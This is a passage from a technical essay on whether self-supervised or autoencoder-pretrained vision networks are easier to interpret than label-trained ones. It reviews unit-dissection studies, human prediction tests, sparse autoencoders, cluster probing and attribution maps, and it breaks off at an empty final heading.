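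A control would help to interpret the figure of one half, because units also change concepts during ordinary training. In one run, a unit detected roads before it detected cars. Continuing to train on the original data set for the same number of steps would show how many units change concepts without a change of task.

The shift could be larger for autoencoder pretraining, because reconstruction differs more from classification than two classification tasks differ from each other. It could also be smaller in the early layers, since the weights there change little during fine-tuning. One could measure the shift by applying Network Dissection to a convolutional autoencoder trained on photographs, before and after fine-tuning.

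### Can people predict when a unit is active?

Network Dissection is limited to the concepts in Broden, so it may miss very specific ones. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would overlap poorly with "chair". *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) avoided fixed concepts by testing whether people could predict a unit's behaviour from examples. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then had to choose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

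The researchers tested 767 units from nine networks. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The networks' classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but this made little difference to how often people were right. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014.

Two of the nine networks shared architectures with others in the study but were trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images with captions, on 400 million such pairs instead of ImageNet labels. Here too, the average score hardly changed. But in the CLIP networks, later layers were easier to predict than early ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the same architectures trained on labels. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the larger data set caused this, though the training task also differed. The study shows that large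 changes in training can have little effect on how predictable single units are, but it can't settle the question for autoencoders because none of the nine networks learned by reconstruction.

The scores of about 80% overstate how easy the units are to understand, because the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's activations. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers used slightly less extreme images. Synthetic pictures made with a refined form of activation maximisation helped less than photographs for every network on which the researchers tried them, and people who relied on them did little better than chance when the new images were slightly less extreme. This weakens the early evidence from stacked autoencoders, because a picture that looks meaningful may not help anyone predict what the unit does.

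Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They replaced the nine strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which should have given people almost no information. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% of the time for a vision transformer, apparently because they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong image. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, so the transformer scored further above its new baseline than ResNet-50 did.

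This also affects the largest comparison so far, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), which replaced human participants with an automated score and applied it to more than 70 million units from 835 networks. Units tended to be less interpretable in networks that classified better, and the same trend appeared during training. The score correlates well with human results and, according to the Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reproduces the 2023 ranking of networks. That agreement is weaker support for the score if the 2023 ranking partly reflects how easily people could eliminate the wrong image.

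The trend also seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that the frozen features of networks with more object detectors were better for classifying new data sets. Their correlation may largely reflect the gap between two groups, since networks trained on labels had both more object detectors and higher accuracy than self-supervised ones. The two measures also capture different properties. From a few examples, people may find it easier to predict a unit that responds to stripes, which isn't an object detector, than one that responds to dogs in any pose, which is.

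### A comparison of training methods from 2026

Colin and colleagues then compared six vision transformers using two tests they devised. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to each network's activations instead of testing single units. This tool breaks the activations down into thousands of directions, only a few of which are active at once, so researchers can study a network's features even when its single units each respond to several unrelated things. Despite its name, it takes no part in training the network.

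For each feature, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic picture. In one test, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

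| Network | Training | Score for locating features | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |

ViT-B did better than all four networks of similar size trained without class labels. The smaller ViT-S also did better than all four on both measures, but only narrowly better than DINOv3 and CLIP on the clicking test.

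The scoring of the clicks doesn't explain this lead. A score of 50 means the feature is as active at the chosen spot as on average across the image. Colin and colleagues treat this as chance level, but random clicks would score below 50 for a feature that is active in only a small area, because most of the image is then below average. Such features were more common in the networks with high scores, so the scoring probably puts the networks trained on labels at a slight disadvantage.

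The choice of features is a bigger concern. The researchers picked those that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs, and this may favour networks trained to label such images.

The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features were. The rank correlation with the score for locating features was 0.91, though this is fragile with only six networks. For single units, the 2023 study found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people could predict it. The two DINO networks still fit the pattern, as DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. The comparison didn't include a masked autoencoder, which has to restore local detail and so might also have local features. If it does, it could score higher than DINOv2 even though neither uses labels.

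People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 scored lowest in the clicking test. This is a good reason to be wary of studies that judged pretrained features by how clear they looked.

### Shorter rules and fewer object detectors

In the MNIST experiment, the autoencoder's hidden units had shorter rules than those of the ReLU network trained on labels, while self-supervised networks have fewer object detectors than networks trained on labels. The same network could have both shorter rules and fewer object detectors, although these results may seem to conflict.

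A rule predicts a unit's activity from the layer directly below. A texture such as stripes can be a simple combination of edges, so a unit that detects it might need only a short rule. A dog detector must respond to many combinations of fur, ears and legs, so its rule is likely to be long even though "dog" is a clear description. If reconstruction produces simpler features than classification does, it should lead to both shorter rules and fewer object detectors. This would also fit the lack of accurate rules for the autoencoder's softmax layer, since a few object detectors can be enough to explain a decision, but it would take many texture detectors.

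The two methods also define "active" differently. Network Dissection counts only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, whereas Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose the threshold that is most informative about the network's answer. A unit could match a concept well at its highest activations but have no short rule at the lower threshold. The first method was also applied to photographs and the second to digits.

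One could use an existing AlexNet trained on labels to test whether simpler features explain the autoencoder's advantage. The test would involve searching for M-of-N rules for a random sample of texture detectors and object detectors from the last convolutional layer. These units all have the same number of inputs, so their complexity scores are comparable. Each unit should use its 0.5% threshold, and the comparison should correct for the trivial rule "never active", which would be wrong at only 0.5% of all positions. If the texture detectors don't have shorter rules at the same corrected fidelity, simpler features probably don't explain the advantage.

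## Does the answer change when whole representations are examined?

Tests of single units tend to favour networks trained on labels, but they can miss a concept that is represented by a combination of units. Methods that examine a whole layer avoid this problem. Networks trained on labels still score higher with these methods, although part of their lead comes from how researchers score them.

### Concepts that no single unit holds

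Suppose a unit is active wherever an image shows any of 30 concepts, each covering the same area. Its overlap with each concept is 1/30, or 0.033. Network Dissection requires an overlap above 0.04, so it doesn't count the unit as a detector for anything. Suppose a second unit also responds to 30 such concepts, and the only one the two units share is dogs. The two are active together only on dogs, so the pair is a perfect dog detector, even though neither unit counts as a detector on its own.

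Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for such combinations in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They scored each of the layer's 256 units by the similarity of its five most activating images. They then summed the activations of every pair of units and scored the sums the same way. Most sums scored lower than the higher-scoring unit in the pair, but a good fraction scored higher, including some from units whose activations were uncorrelated.

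The researchers also sorted the images into clusters with similar activations and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than single units. The researchers used only an early layer because their similarity measure, which relies on a neural network, matched human choices well only in early layers.

Single-unit tests may understate autoencoders in particular, because reconstruction does little to keep concepts in separate units.

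### Predicting clusters from concepts

One way to test a whole layer is to ask whether it groups images in a way that makes sense to people. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, do this in four steps:

1. Run the ImageNet training images through a frozen network and record the activations near its output.
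2. Sort the images into 1,000 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that puts images with similar activations together.
3. Describe each image by a list of concepts that are present or absent. The list includes ImageNet's own 1,000 labels. Classifiers trained on other labelled data supply the rest, which cover objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict an image's cluster from its list of concepts, and test it on other images.

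An ordinary probe predicts a concept from the activations, while this one works in reverse. The score is an information gain, like the one that Odense uses to choose thresholds. It measures how much the entropy $H$ of the cluster $c$ drops once the concepts $y$ are known:

$$I(c, y) = H(c) - H(c \mid y).$$

Suppose there are four equally large clusters of red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The entropy of the clusters is 2 bits. Knowing the shape alone leaves 1 bit, and knowing both shape and colour leaves none, so the two concepts together give the full 2 bits. An ordinary linear probe might miss the colour if the clusters lie at the corners of a square with the two red ones diagonally opposite each other, because no straight line then separates red from blue. This arrangement doesn't affect the reverse probe, which only has to match each combination of concepts, such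 as "red" and "square", with one cluster.

The true value of $H(c \mid y)$ is hard to compute, so Laina and colleagues use the classifier's average cross-entropy error on the test images instead. Apart from sampling noise, this can't be lower than the true value, so the score is a cautious estimate. They then normalise the score, and the results below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

K-means depends on the distances between activation vectors, and a rotation $Q$ preserves them, since $\lVert Qa - Qb \rVert = \lVert a - b \rVert$. K-means would therefore find the same clusters in a network with one concept per unit as in one where a rotation has thoroughly mixed those concepts across units. The clusters aren't exactly the same in practice, because Laina and colleagues standardise the activations before clustering. If they rescale each unit separately, a rotation can change the distances somewhat.

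Because the score is unaffected by rotation, it doesn't show where in the layer a concept is. It can be high even if no unit has a short rule or a recognisable label.

### Which networks group images most sensibly?

These are some of the results for networks trained on ImageNet. Linear accuracy is the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen features.

| Architecture | Training method | Linear accuracy | Information score |
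|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v1 (contrastive) | 60.6% | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 (contrastive) | 67.7% | 64.8 |
| ResNet-50 | PCL-v2 (contrastive, with clustering) | 67.6% | 68.9 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO (matches views of an image) | 75.3% | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV (clustering) | 75.3% | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepCluster-v2 (clustering) | 74.3% | 70.9 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 (contrastive) | 74.6% | 71.5 |
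| ResNet-50 | OBoW (predicts visual words) | 73.8% | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | labels | – | 83.2 |
| Vision transformer | MoCo-v3 | 76.7% | 79.1 |
| Vision transformer | DINO | 78.2% | 81.5 |
| Vision transformer | labels | – | 94.4 |

Contrastive methods train a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image and different activations to different images. Clustering methods alternate between grouping the images and training the network to predict the groups.

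Within each architecture, the network trained on labels scores highest by more than 11 points. Among the other networks, the score mostly rises with linear accuracy. However, PCL-v2 scores four points higher than MoCo-v2 at nearly the same accuracy, and Laina and colleagues conclude that clustering methods generally produce more interpretable representations. SwAV is an exception, since it does no better than DINO at the same accuracy.

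A network can score well on this cluster-based test without being trained with clustering. Laina and colleagues note that MoCo-v3, which doesn't use clustering, is at the top of the ResNet-50 ranking, and that the ranking stays mostly the same with up to 3,000 clusters. Clustering during training may still help a network do well on this test.

Architecture matters about as much as labels do. Switching from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer raises the score by 7.6 points for MoCo-v3, 12.7 for DINO and 11.2 for training on labels. The same switch raises the linear accuracy of the two self-supervised methods by only two to three points.

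None of the networks learned by reconstructing images. OBoW is perhaps the closest, since it predicts which "visual words" (types of local feature) occur in an image. Its high score is mildly encouraging for methods that predict an image's content, but a visual word leaves out most of the pixel detail that an autoencoder has to reproduce.

### The labels are part of the test

The list of concepts includes ImageNet's labels, so a network trained on those labels has a built-in advantage. If its clusters matched the classes exactly, the list would predict the clusters perfectly.

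Two results in the paper's appendix allow a rough correction. Laina and colleagues treated ImageNet's 1,000 classes as clusters and predicted them from the other concepts alone, which gave a score of 64.2. They also scored six self-supervised ResNet-50s with ImageNet's labels left out of the list of concepts. Those scores ranged from 59.9 to 64.8, with OBoW the highest. By this standard, the better self-supervised networks group images about as sensibly as ImageNet's own classes do.

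Laina and colleagues don't draw this comparison, and they don't report the label-trained network's score with ImageNet's labels removed from the list. Its clusters follow the classes closely but not perfectly, so that score is probably near 64. If so, removing the labels would eliminate most of its lead. When a measure is based on agreement with the class labels, networks trained on those labels will score higher, even if other networks group images in ways that people find just as natural.

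Some of the self-supervised clusters make sense even though they differ from the ImageNet classes. Two clusters might both contain French horns, for example, one with people playing them and one without. Others separate flying birds from perched ones, or the inside of a building from the outside. ImageNet gives each image a single label, so a test that used only those labels would treat these distinctions as noise.

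Low-level concepts contributed little. When Laina and colleagues added textures and colours to ImageNet's labels, the score rose by 1.0 points for MoCo-v1 and 0.1 for OBoW, and fell by 0.4 for MoCo-v3. This seems to differ from the earlier finding that self-supervised networks have mostly texture detectors, but those networks were older AlexNets. A texture may also help to predict an object label but add little once the label is known.

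One could apply the method to the three MNIST networks by clustering the images according to the activations of the 128 fully connected units. The concepts could include the digit, the thickness and slant of the writing, and whether there is a closed loop. Scoring the networks with and without the digit among the concepts would show whether the autoencoder groups images sensibly by something other than the digit.

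### Sparse autoencoders are not a form of pretraining

Clusters describe groups of images, but a researcher may want to find the individual concepts that a layer combines. The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, which Colin and colleagues used in their comparison. Given a layer's activations $a$, it computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = D^{\top}h + b_d,$$

and training minimises

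$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \phi \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

Each entry of $h$ has its own direction, a row of $D$. Researchers call the full set of directions the dictionary. The second term keeps most entries of $h$ at zero.

Autoencoder pretraining uses images to set a network's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained on the activations of a finished network without changing its weights. A researcher can therefore fit a sparse autoencoder to a network trained on labels just as easily as to a pretrained one. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as tools applied after training and argues for building sparsity into training instead. This would change the network, so it is closer to the penalty that Ngan and colleagues used to get shorter rules.

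As the dictionary grows, one direction may split into several more specific ones, and a large enough dictionary could have a separate direction for every image. Odense and d'Avila Garcez found no accurate rules in terms of units for the softmax layer of the MNIST autoencoder. Searching again with sparse directions as the inputs could reveal short rules. But if the dictionary were large enough to contain a direction for "looks like a 7", a short rule would be almost guaranteed and wouldn't explain much. All three networks would therefore need dictionaries of the same size, with the same number of active directions per image.

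### What sparse autoencoders have shown about training methods

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) mainly claims that the directions a sparse autoencoder learns tend to respond to a single concept each. The paper introduces a score for this property and notes that researchers have mostly applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP, but also to other vision networks such as DINOv2.

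*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares those two networks. In CLIP, which learned from images with captions, it finds directions for visual patterns specific to certain countries, such as landmarks and sporting events. It also finds directions that respond to the same thing in different artistic styles. The paper suggests that learning from language gives CLIP knowledge of the world that purely visual training can't provide.

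The paper tests its labels by intervening on the network. Changing the directions that corresponded to bird markings changed the predicted species as expected. This is stronger evidence than a set of matching pictures, because it shows that the network uses those directions. But the paper's comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 concerns what kinds of concept the networks contain, not which is easier to explain. It also can't isolate the effect of captions, because the two networks learned from different images.

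Colin and colleagues found that people understood the directions more easily when the networks had been trained on labels. The dictionaries in their study had ten times as many directions as the layer had units, 7,680 for most networks, and at most 38 could be active for each patch of an image. They chose this method partly because they had found earlier, in convolutional networks, that testing single units can hide differences between networks when superposition affects some networks more than others. Uneven superposition may be why the 2023 study of single units found almost no differences.

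They also compared how similar things are in the networks' representations with how similar people judge them to be. Networks that matched people on broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, tended to have directions that people found easier to locate (a correlation of 0.84). Matching people on fine visual detail didn't help. If this holds for more than six networks, it counts against pixel reconstruction, which rewards fine detail and doesn't use categories.

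The networks trained on labels may have had another advantage, because Colin and colleagues fitted every dictionary to ImageNet photographs. A network trained on a much wider range of images may represent many concepts that rarely occur in ImageNet, and a dictionary fitted to ImageNet would miss them.

### Fitting directions to the activations or to the answer

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has the same weakness as autoencoder pretraining: it has to reproduce whatever varies most, even if that has no effect on the network's answer. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested this on GPT2-small, a small language model that predicts the next piece of a text. They compared three kinds of sparse autoencoder, all with the same sparsity penalty:

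- The local kind reproduces the activations of one layer.
- The end-to-end kind preserves the model's output. The researchers replace the layer's activations with $\hat{a}$, run the rest of the model, and penalise any change in the predicted probabilities.
- The combined kind preserves the output and also the activations of all later layers.

With $y$ for the model's original probabilities and $\hat{y}$ for those after the replacement, the error for the combined kind at layer $l$ of $L$ is

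$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert h \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the later layers. Dropping the last term gives the end-to-end kind. The language model stays frozen in all three cases.

Preserving the output took far fewer directions. In layer 6, the local kind used 69 active directions at a time, the end-to-end kind 28 and the combined kind 37, for a similar loss in the model's prediction quality. Much of what the local kind learned was evidently of little use to the model. For example, Braun and colleagues found one direction that hardly affected the output but that the local kind reproduced accurately.

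To measure interpretability, they had one language model write an explanation of a direction from five examples that activated it strongly. A second model then used the explanation to predict how active the direction was on other examples. They scored about 200 directions from each sparse autoencoder and compared the local and combined kinds in three layers:

| Layer | Active directions, local | Active directions, combined | Which is more interpretable? |
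|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 | 36.2 | combined (p = 0.005) |
| 6 | 69.4 | 36.8 | combined (p = 0.0005) |
| 10 | 162.7 | 70.2 | no significant difference |

The sparse autoencoders in each row raise the model's prediction error by similar amounts. When the researchers instead compared autoencoders with similar numbers of active directions, they found no difference in interpretability, but the local ones raised the error more. In layer 2, for example, the local ones raised it by 0.101 and the combined ones by 0.039. So the combined autoencoders may have more interpretable directions mainly because they need fewer active at a time. This can't be the full explanation, because in layer 10 they also used fewer than half as many, with no significant gain in interpretability.

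The end-to-end kind found quite different directions when the researchers retrained it from another random start, whereas the local and combined kinds found similar directions each time. Many solutions can preserve the output, and adding a reconstruction term seems to narrow them down. This is a point in favour of reconstruction, since an explanation is less convincing if it changes with the random start.

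The experiment is only an analogy for the two ways of training an image classifier, because it varies the directions used to explain a fixed network, while pretraining changes the network itself. The closest training equivalent of the combined directions is Xie and Thuerey's method, which trains a network on labels and reconstruction together. Training the digit network this way would add a useful fourth network to the MNIST comparison.

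### How explainable is an untrained network?

Braun and colleagues also worry that a sparse autoencoder may learn more about the structure of the data than about the network's computation. Photographs contain edges, colours and objects whether or not a network has learned anything from them. One can test for this by applying the same measure to an untrained network with random weights.

Klindt and colleagues ran this control on their ResNet-50, using an automatic version of the test in which people choose which of two new images activates a unit more. The directions they found by clustering were already more predictable than single units before training, and they cite an earlier study that found the same in a language model. Training did change what the directions responded to. Colour similarity best predicted which image would activate a direction in the untrained network, while in the trained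 network the best predictor was whether the images had the same label.

Simple arithmetic partly explains the role of colour. Klindt and colleagues averaged each convolutional unit's activation over all positions in the image. For a linear unit with weight $w_{c,j}$ for colour channel $c$ at place $j$ in its grid, and with no bias, this average is roughly

$$\sum_c \Big(\sum_j w_{c,j}\Big)\,\bar{x}_c,$$

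where $\bar{x}_c$ is the average brightness of channel $c$ over the whole image. The pattern of the weights within the grid has dropped out, and only the image's average colour matters. The images that activate a random unit most will therefore tend to have similar colours, and a person could predict its behaviour quite well. The layer they tested comes after several nonlinear steps, so this can't account for everything.

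An untrained network with the same architecture is a baseline for measuring how much each training method changes the score. Suppose a pretrained network scores 80 on some measure of explainability, a network trained on labels scores 75, and the untrained network scores 70. Pretraining added ten points and training on labels added five. If the untrained network had scored 78 and the other scores were the same, one would conclude that pretraining added almost nothing and that training on labels made the features harder to explain.

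The untrained baseline doesn't cancel out when the architectures differ, so the vision transformers' lead in the ranking by Laina and colleagues could come partly from how a transformer processes images before training. Neither their ranking nor the study by Colin and colleagues includes an untrained network, so it isn't clear how much of each score comes from training.

An idealised random unit provides a baseline for the error of M-of-N rules. The unit has 144 independent true-or-false inputs, each true half the time, with normally distributed weights, and it is active on half of the images. A rule that checks whether at least half of the 20 literals with the largest weights are true would be wrong about 25% of the time. The MNIST autoencoder's rules had an error of 6.1% at about that length, if the figure refers to the second convolutional layer. This suggests that its units are simpler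 than random ones, but the inputs of a real unit are correlated, and units that are rarely active have low errors anyway. Both effects could bring the error of an untrained digit network much closer to 6.1%.

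## Are the predictions of a pretrained network easier to explain?

Most people who ask for an explanation want to know why the network made a particular decision, such as classifying an image as a 7. The usual answer is an attribution map, which marks the parts of the image that contributed to the decision. Networks pretrained without labels do about as well on these maps as networks trained on labels, and sometimes much better. However, the search found short rules for the last layer in the end-to-end digit networks but not in the autoencoder.

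### How to make a map and how to score it

If the score for "dog" is a weighted sum of pixels, $z = \sum_i w_i x_i$, then pixel $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$, and the contributions add up to the score. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so attribution methods have to approximate. One of them, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the real image $x$, and averages the slope of the score along the way:

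$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The averaging matters when the score levels off. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 1 the slope is zero, so a method that used only that slope would give the pixel no credit, while integrated gradients credits it for the full rise. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the class score back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs at every layer until it reaches the pixels.

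Nobody knows what the correct map for a photograph looks like, so researchers use indirect tests. In the grid pointing game, they put nine photographs of different classes into a 3×3 grid and make a map for one of the classes. With $A^+(p)$ for the positive contribution of pixel $p$, the score is the share that falls in the right cell:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell}_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{9}\sum_{p \in \text{cell}_j} A^+(p)}.$$

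A map spread evenly over the grid scores 11%. The energy pointing game uses an ordinary photograph, and the score is the share of the map inside a hand-drawn box around the object. If a network recognises boats by the water, a faithful map marks the water and gets a low score. The grid avoids this problem because water in the boat's cell counts as correct, but it looks unlike any image the network was trained on.

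### The same features can give different maps

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) varied both the pretraining and how the final classifier learns. They used networks pretrained with labels, with one of three self-supervised methods (MoCo-v2, BYOL and DINO), or with CLIP. They froze each network, trained a linear classifier on top with ImageNet's labels, and made attribution maps for the classifier's decisions.

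They trained each classifier in two ways. The usual way is softmax with cross-entropy, where the class probabilities must sum to 1, so a higher probability for one class leaves less for the others. The other is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

This matters because a softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Suppose an image of a dog on grass activates one unit for ears and one for grass, both with a value of 1. The weights for "dog" are (3, 0) and those for "cat" are (1, 0), so the scores are 3 and 1, and the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 88%. Adding (0, 5) to the weights of both classes raises the scores to 8 and 6 but leaves the probability at 88%. The ears, which accounted for the whole "dog" score, now account for only 3/8 of it, so most of the map lands on the grass. Gairola and colleagues built two classifiers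 that differ in this way. Their predictions are identical for every image, yet in one example their grid scores were 65.7% and 11.9%.

Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom. In the example, adding 5 to the "cat" score would raise the predicted probability of "cat" from 73% to 99.8%, and training would penalise that.

These are the grid scores for ResNet-50 networks. The last two columns are for B-cos networks, a special design in which the output for each image can be written exactly as a weighted sum of its pixels:

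| Pretraining | LRP, softmax | LRP, yes-or-no | B-cos, softmax | B-cos, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 9% | 32% | 15% | 87% |
| MoCo-v2 | 50% | 80% | 48% | 81% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 43% | 71% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 43% | 80% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | – | – |

Changing the classifier's training raised every score in the table. In the ordinary networks trained on labels or with the three self-supervised methods, it changed classification accuracy by less than one point. But with GradCAM, another popular attribution method, the yes-or-no classifier didn't consistently improve scores in ordinary networks.

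### Does the pretraining matter less than the classifier?

Gairola and colleagues conclude that the classifier's training matters much more than the pretraining. Their B-cos results support this. With yes-or-no classifiers, the four kinds of pretraining scored within 16 points of each other, while changing how the classifier was trained added 28 to 72 points.

The ordinary networks fit the conclusion less well. Switching the classifier gained 18 to 40 points, but with yes-or-no classifiers the gap between DINO and training on labels is 60 points. Integrated gradients shows a similar gap, with 28% for the network trained on labels and 69% to 83% for the three self-supervised ones. The network trained on labels ranks last among the ordinary networks and first among the B-cos ones, so no kind of pretraining is always best, but that doesn't mean pretraining has little effect.

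Tests on ordinary photographs suggest the same conclusion. In vision transformers, when the object filled less than a quarter of the image, one attribution method placed 26% of its map inside the object's bounding box for models trained on labels, 34% for MoCo-v3 and 40% for DINO. Using the yes-or-no classifier raised each figure by only about two percentage points. With a different attribution method, the share inside the box was 14% or 15% for all three, whichever classifier they used.

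I would therefore not read these results as a ranking of training methods, and the comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers built each network's grids from the images it classified most confidently, so the networks were tested on different images. The self-supervised networks also trained for 200 passes through the data, while those trained with labels had only 100. None of the networks learned by reconstruction.

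Gairola and colleagues replaced the linear classifier on DINO's features with three B-cos layers. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1%, and the grid score with integrated gradients rose from 70% to 89%. Three ordinary layers also raised accuracy, but often lowered the grid score. These results may be relevant to autoencoders because their features often contain class information that a linear layer can't use.

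Adding the same shift to every class's weights doesn't change the softmax's predictions, but it could also have affected the search for rules in the MNIST experiment, because the search orders inputs by the size of their weights. In the dog example, such a shift moves grass from last place to first. This can't fully explain why the search failed on the autoencoder, because the end-to-end networks' weights can be shifted in the same way and the search found short rules for them. But a shared shift would disturb the order more if the autoencoder's classifier relies on many small differences between classes. Subtracting the average of the ten classes' weights before searching would remove the shift and take almost no computation.

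### Explaining an encoder that has no classes

An autoencoder has no class scores, so it isn't obvious which output a map should explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, solve this by combining all the units of the code. If $f(x)$ is the code of the image to be explained, they define a single score for any other image $\tilde{x}$:

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde{x}).$$

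They then apply an ordinary attribution method to this score. If the image has the code (3, 1), for example, the map attributes $3h_1 + h_2$ to the pixels, so the more active unit has more weight. Rotating the code space leaves the score unchanged, because a rotation preserves the dot product of two codes. The map therefore shows which pixels matter to the code as a whole, but can't show what any one unit does.

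They also explain a code by example, which means finding the training images whose codes are closest to it. This needs no labels either.

To compare training methods, they trained four networks on MNIST with the same convolutional encoder, which ends in a code of only four numbers. One reconstructed the image, one removed added noise, one filled in missing pixels (inpainting), and one classified digits. They then measured how strongly the explanations from each pair of encoders correlated, averaged over five runs:

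| Pair of encoders | Attribution maps | Importance of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and denoising | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Reconstruction and inpainting | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Denoising and inpainting | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Classifier and reconstruction | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Classifier and denoising | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Classifier and inpainting | 0.32 | 0.07 |

The classifier's maps resemble the autoencoders' maps at least as much as the autoencoders' maps resemble each other. So on digits, learning from labels doesn't seem to make a network use very different pixels. This fits the finding that reconstruction and classification need similar features when images have a plain background.

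The examples differ more, and Crabbé and van der Schaar think this is because the classifier groups images by a label that is not given to the autoencoders. That is plausible, but the gap is only about 0.03 to 0.06, and the standard deviations are between 0.01 and 0.04. The correlations may also depend heavily on a few pairs of images with nearly identical codes, because an example's importance is one divided by its distance. Ranking the examples first would avoid this.

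The table also lacks a comparison between two encoders trained on the same task from different random starts. If two reconstruction encoders correlated at only 0.45, most of the differences between tasks would be due to chance.

In the pictures shown, the denoising encoder's maps mark small connected areas, while the classifier's mark a few isolated pixels, so the denoising encoder's maps may be easier to look at. But for one ambiguous digit, only the classifier retrieved a training example of the correct class. The reconstruction encoder gave less weight to the loop at the bottom of that digit, and its closest example was less relevant. An example that looks similar but shows a different digit does little to justify a prediction, although it might help to explain a mistake.

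### A rule for the decision and a picture for each unit

For a linear classifier, many attribution methods produce a map that is the weighted sum of the maps for the hidden units. The sum doesn't show what each unit contributed. Odense instead uses a rule to pick out the units that matter and produces a separate map for each one.

His main example is the 3-of-5 rule for person 32 in the Olivetti faces. To illustrate the condition that unit 71 is above its threshold $a$, he copies the network up to the last hidden layer and adds a single output,

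$$\sigma(h_{71} - a),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. LIME can then explain this output as if it were a class. For a condition that requires a unit to be below its threshold, he reverses the signs.

In one photograph of person 32, all five conditions held, and Odense showed maps for three of them. The right cheek mattered for two of the three and the chin for only one. These separate maps let a reader reason about changes to the image, which a single map for the whole decision doesn't. If the cheek also matters for one of the two units not shown, altering it could make three conditions fail, and with only two left, the network would no longer answer "person 32". Altering the chin would probably make no difference.

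The three unit maps didn't fully agree with LIME's map for the decision itself. Only the decision map marked the area above the right eye. Odense suspects that LIME's settings caused the mismatch. A simpler explanation is that he left out unit 154, which depends on that area according to his other pictures. Showing all the conditions that hold would avoid the problem, and this is easy with five conditions.

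The same rule can explain why the network did not choose person 32. A 3-of-5 rule fails exactly when at least three of its five conditions are false, so the explanation is another 3-of-5 rule with every condition reversed. For a photograph of someone else, the maps for these reversed conditions marked the mouth, nose and cheeks.

The explanations also showed that the shoulders mattered for many of the units. The shoulders were light in the photograph of person 32 and dark in the photograph of the other person, so the network may be recognising clothes or lighting as well as faces. If it is, it could fail on new photographs of the same people.

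The pictures for individual units are the weak point. The areas that LIME marked for unit 154 varied between photographs, and when Odense used activation maximisation instead, he got only vague outlines of faces. He calls his experiments a proof of concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar had similar trouble with variational autoencoders designed to give each unit its own meaning. A unit's map could change completely between two similar images, and several units often marked the same area. Stronger pressure to separate the factors didn't reliably make the maps more distinct. They point out that a shape's edges show both its size and its position, so two units with different meanings may well have the same map.

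### Why this doesn't work for the autoencoder

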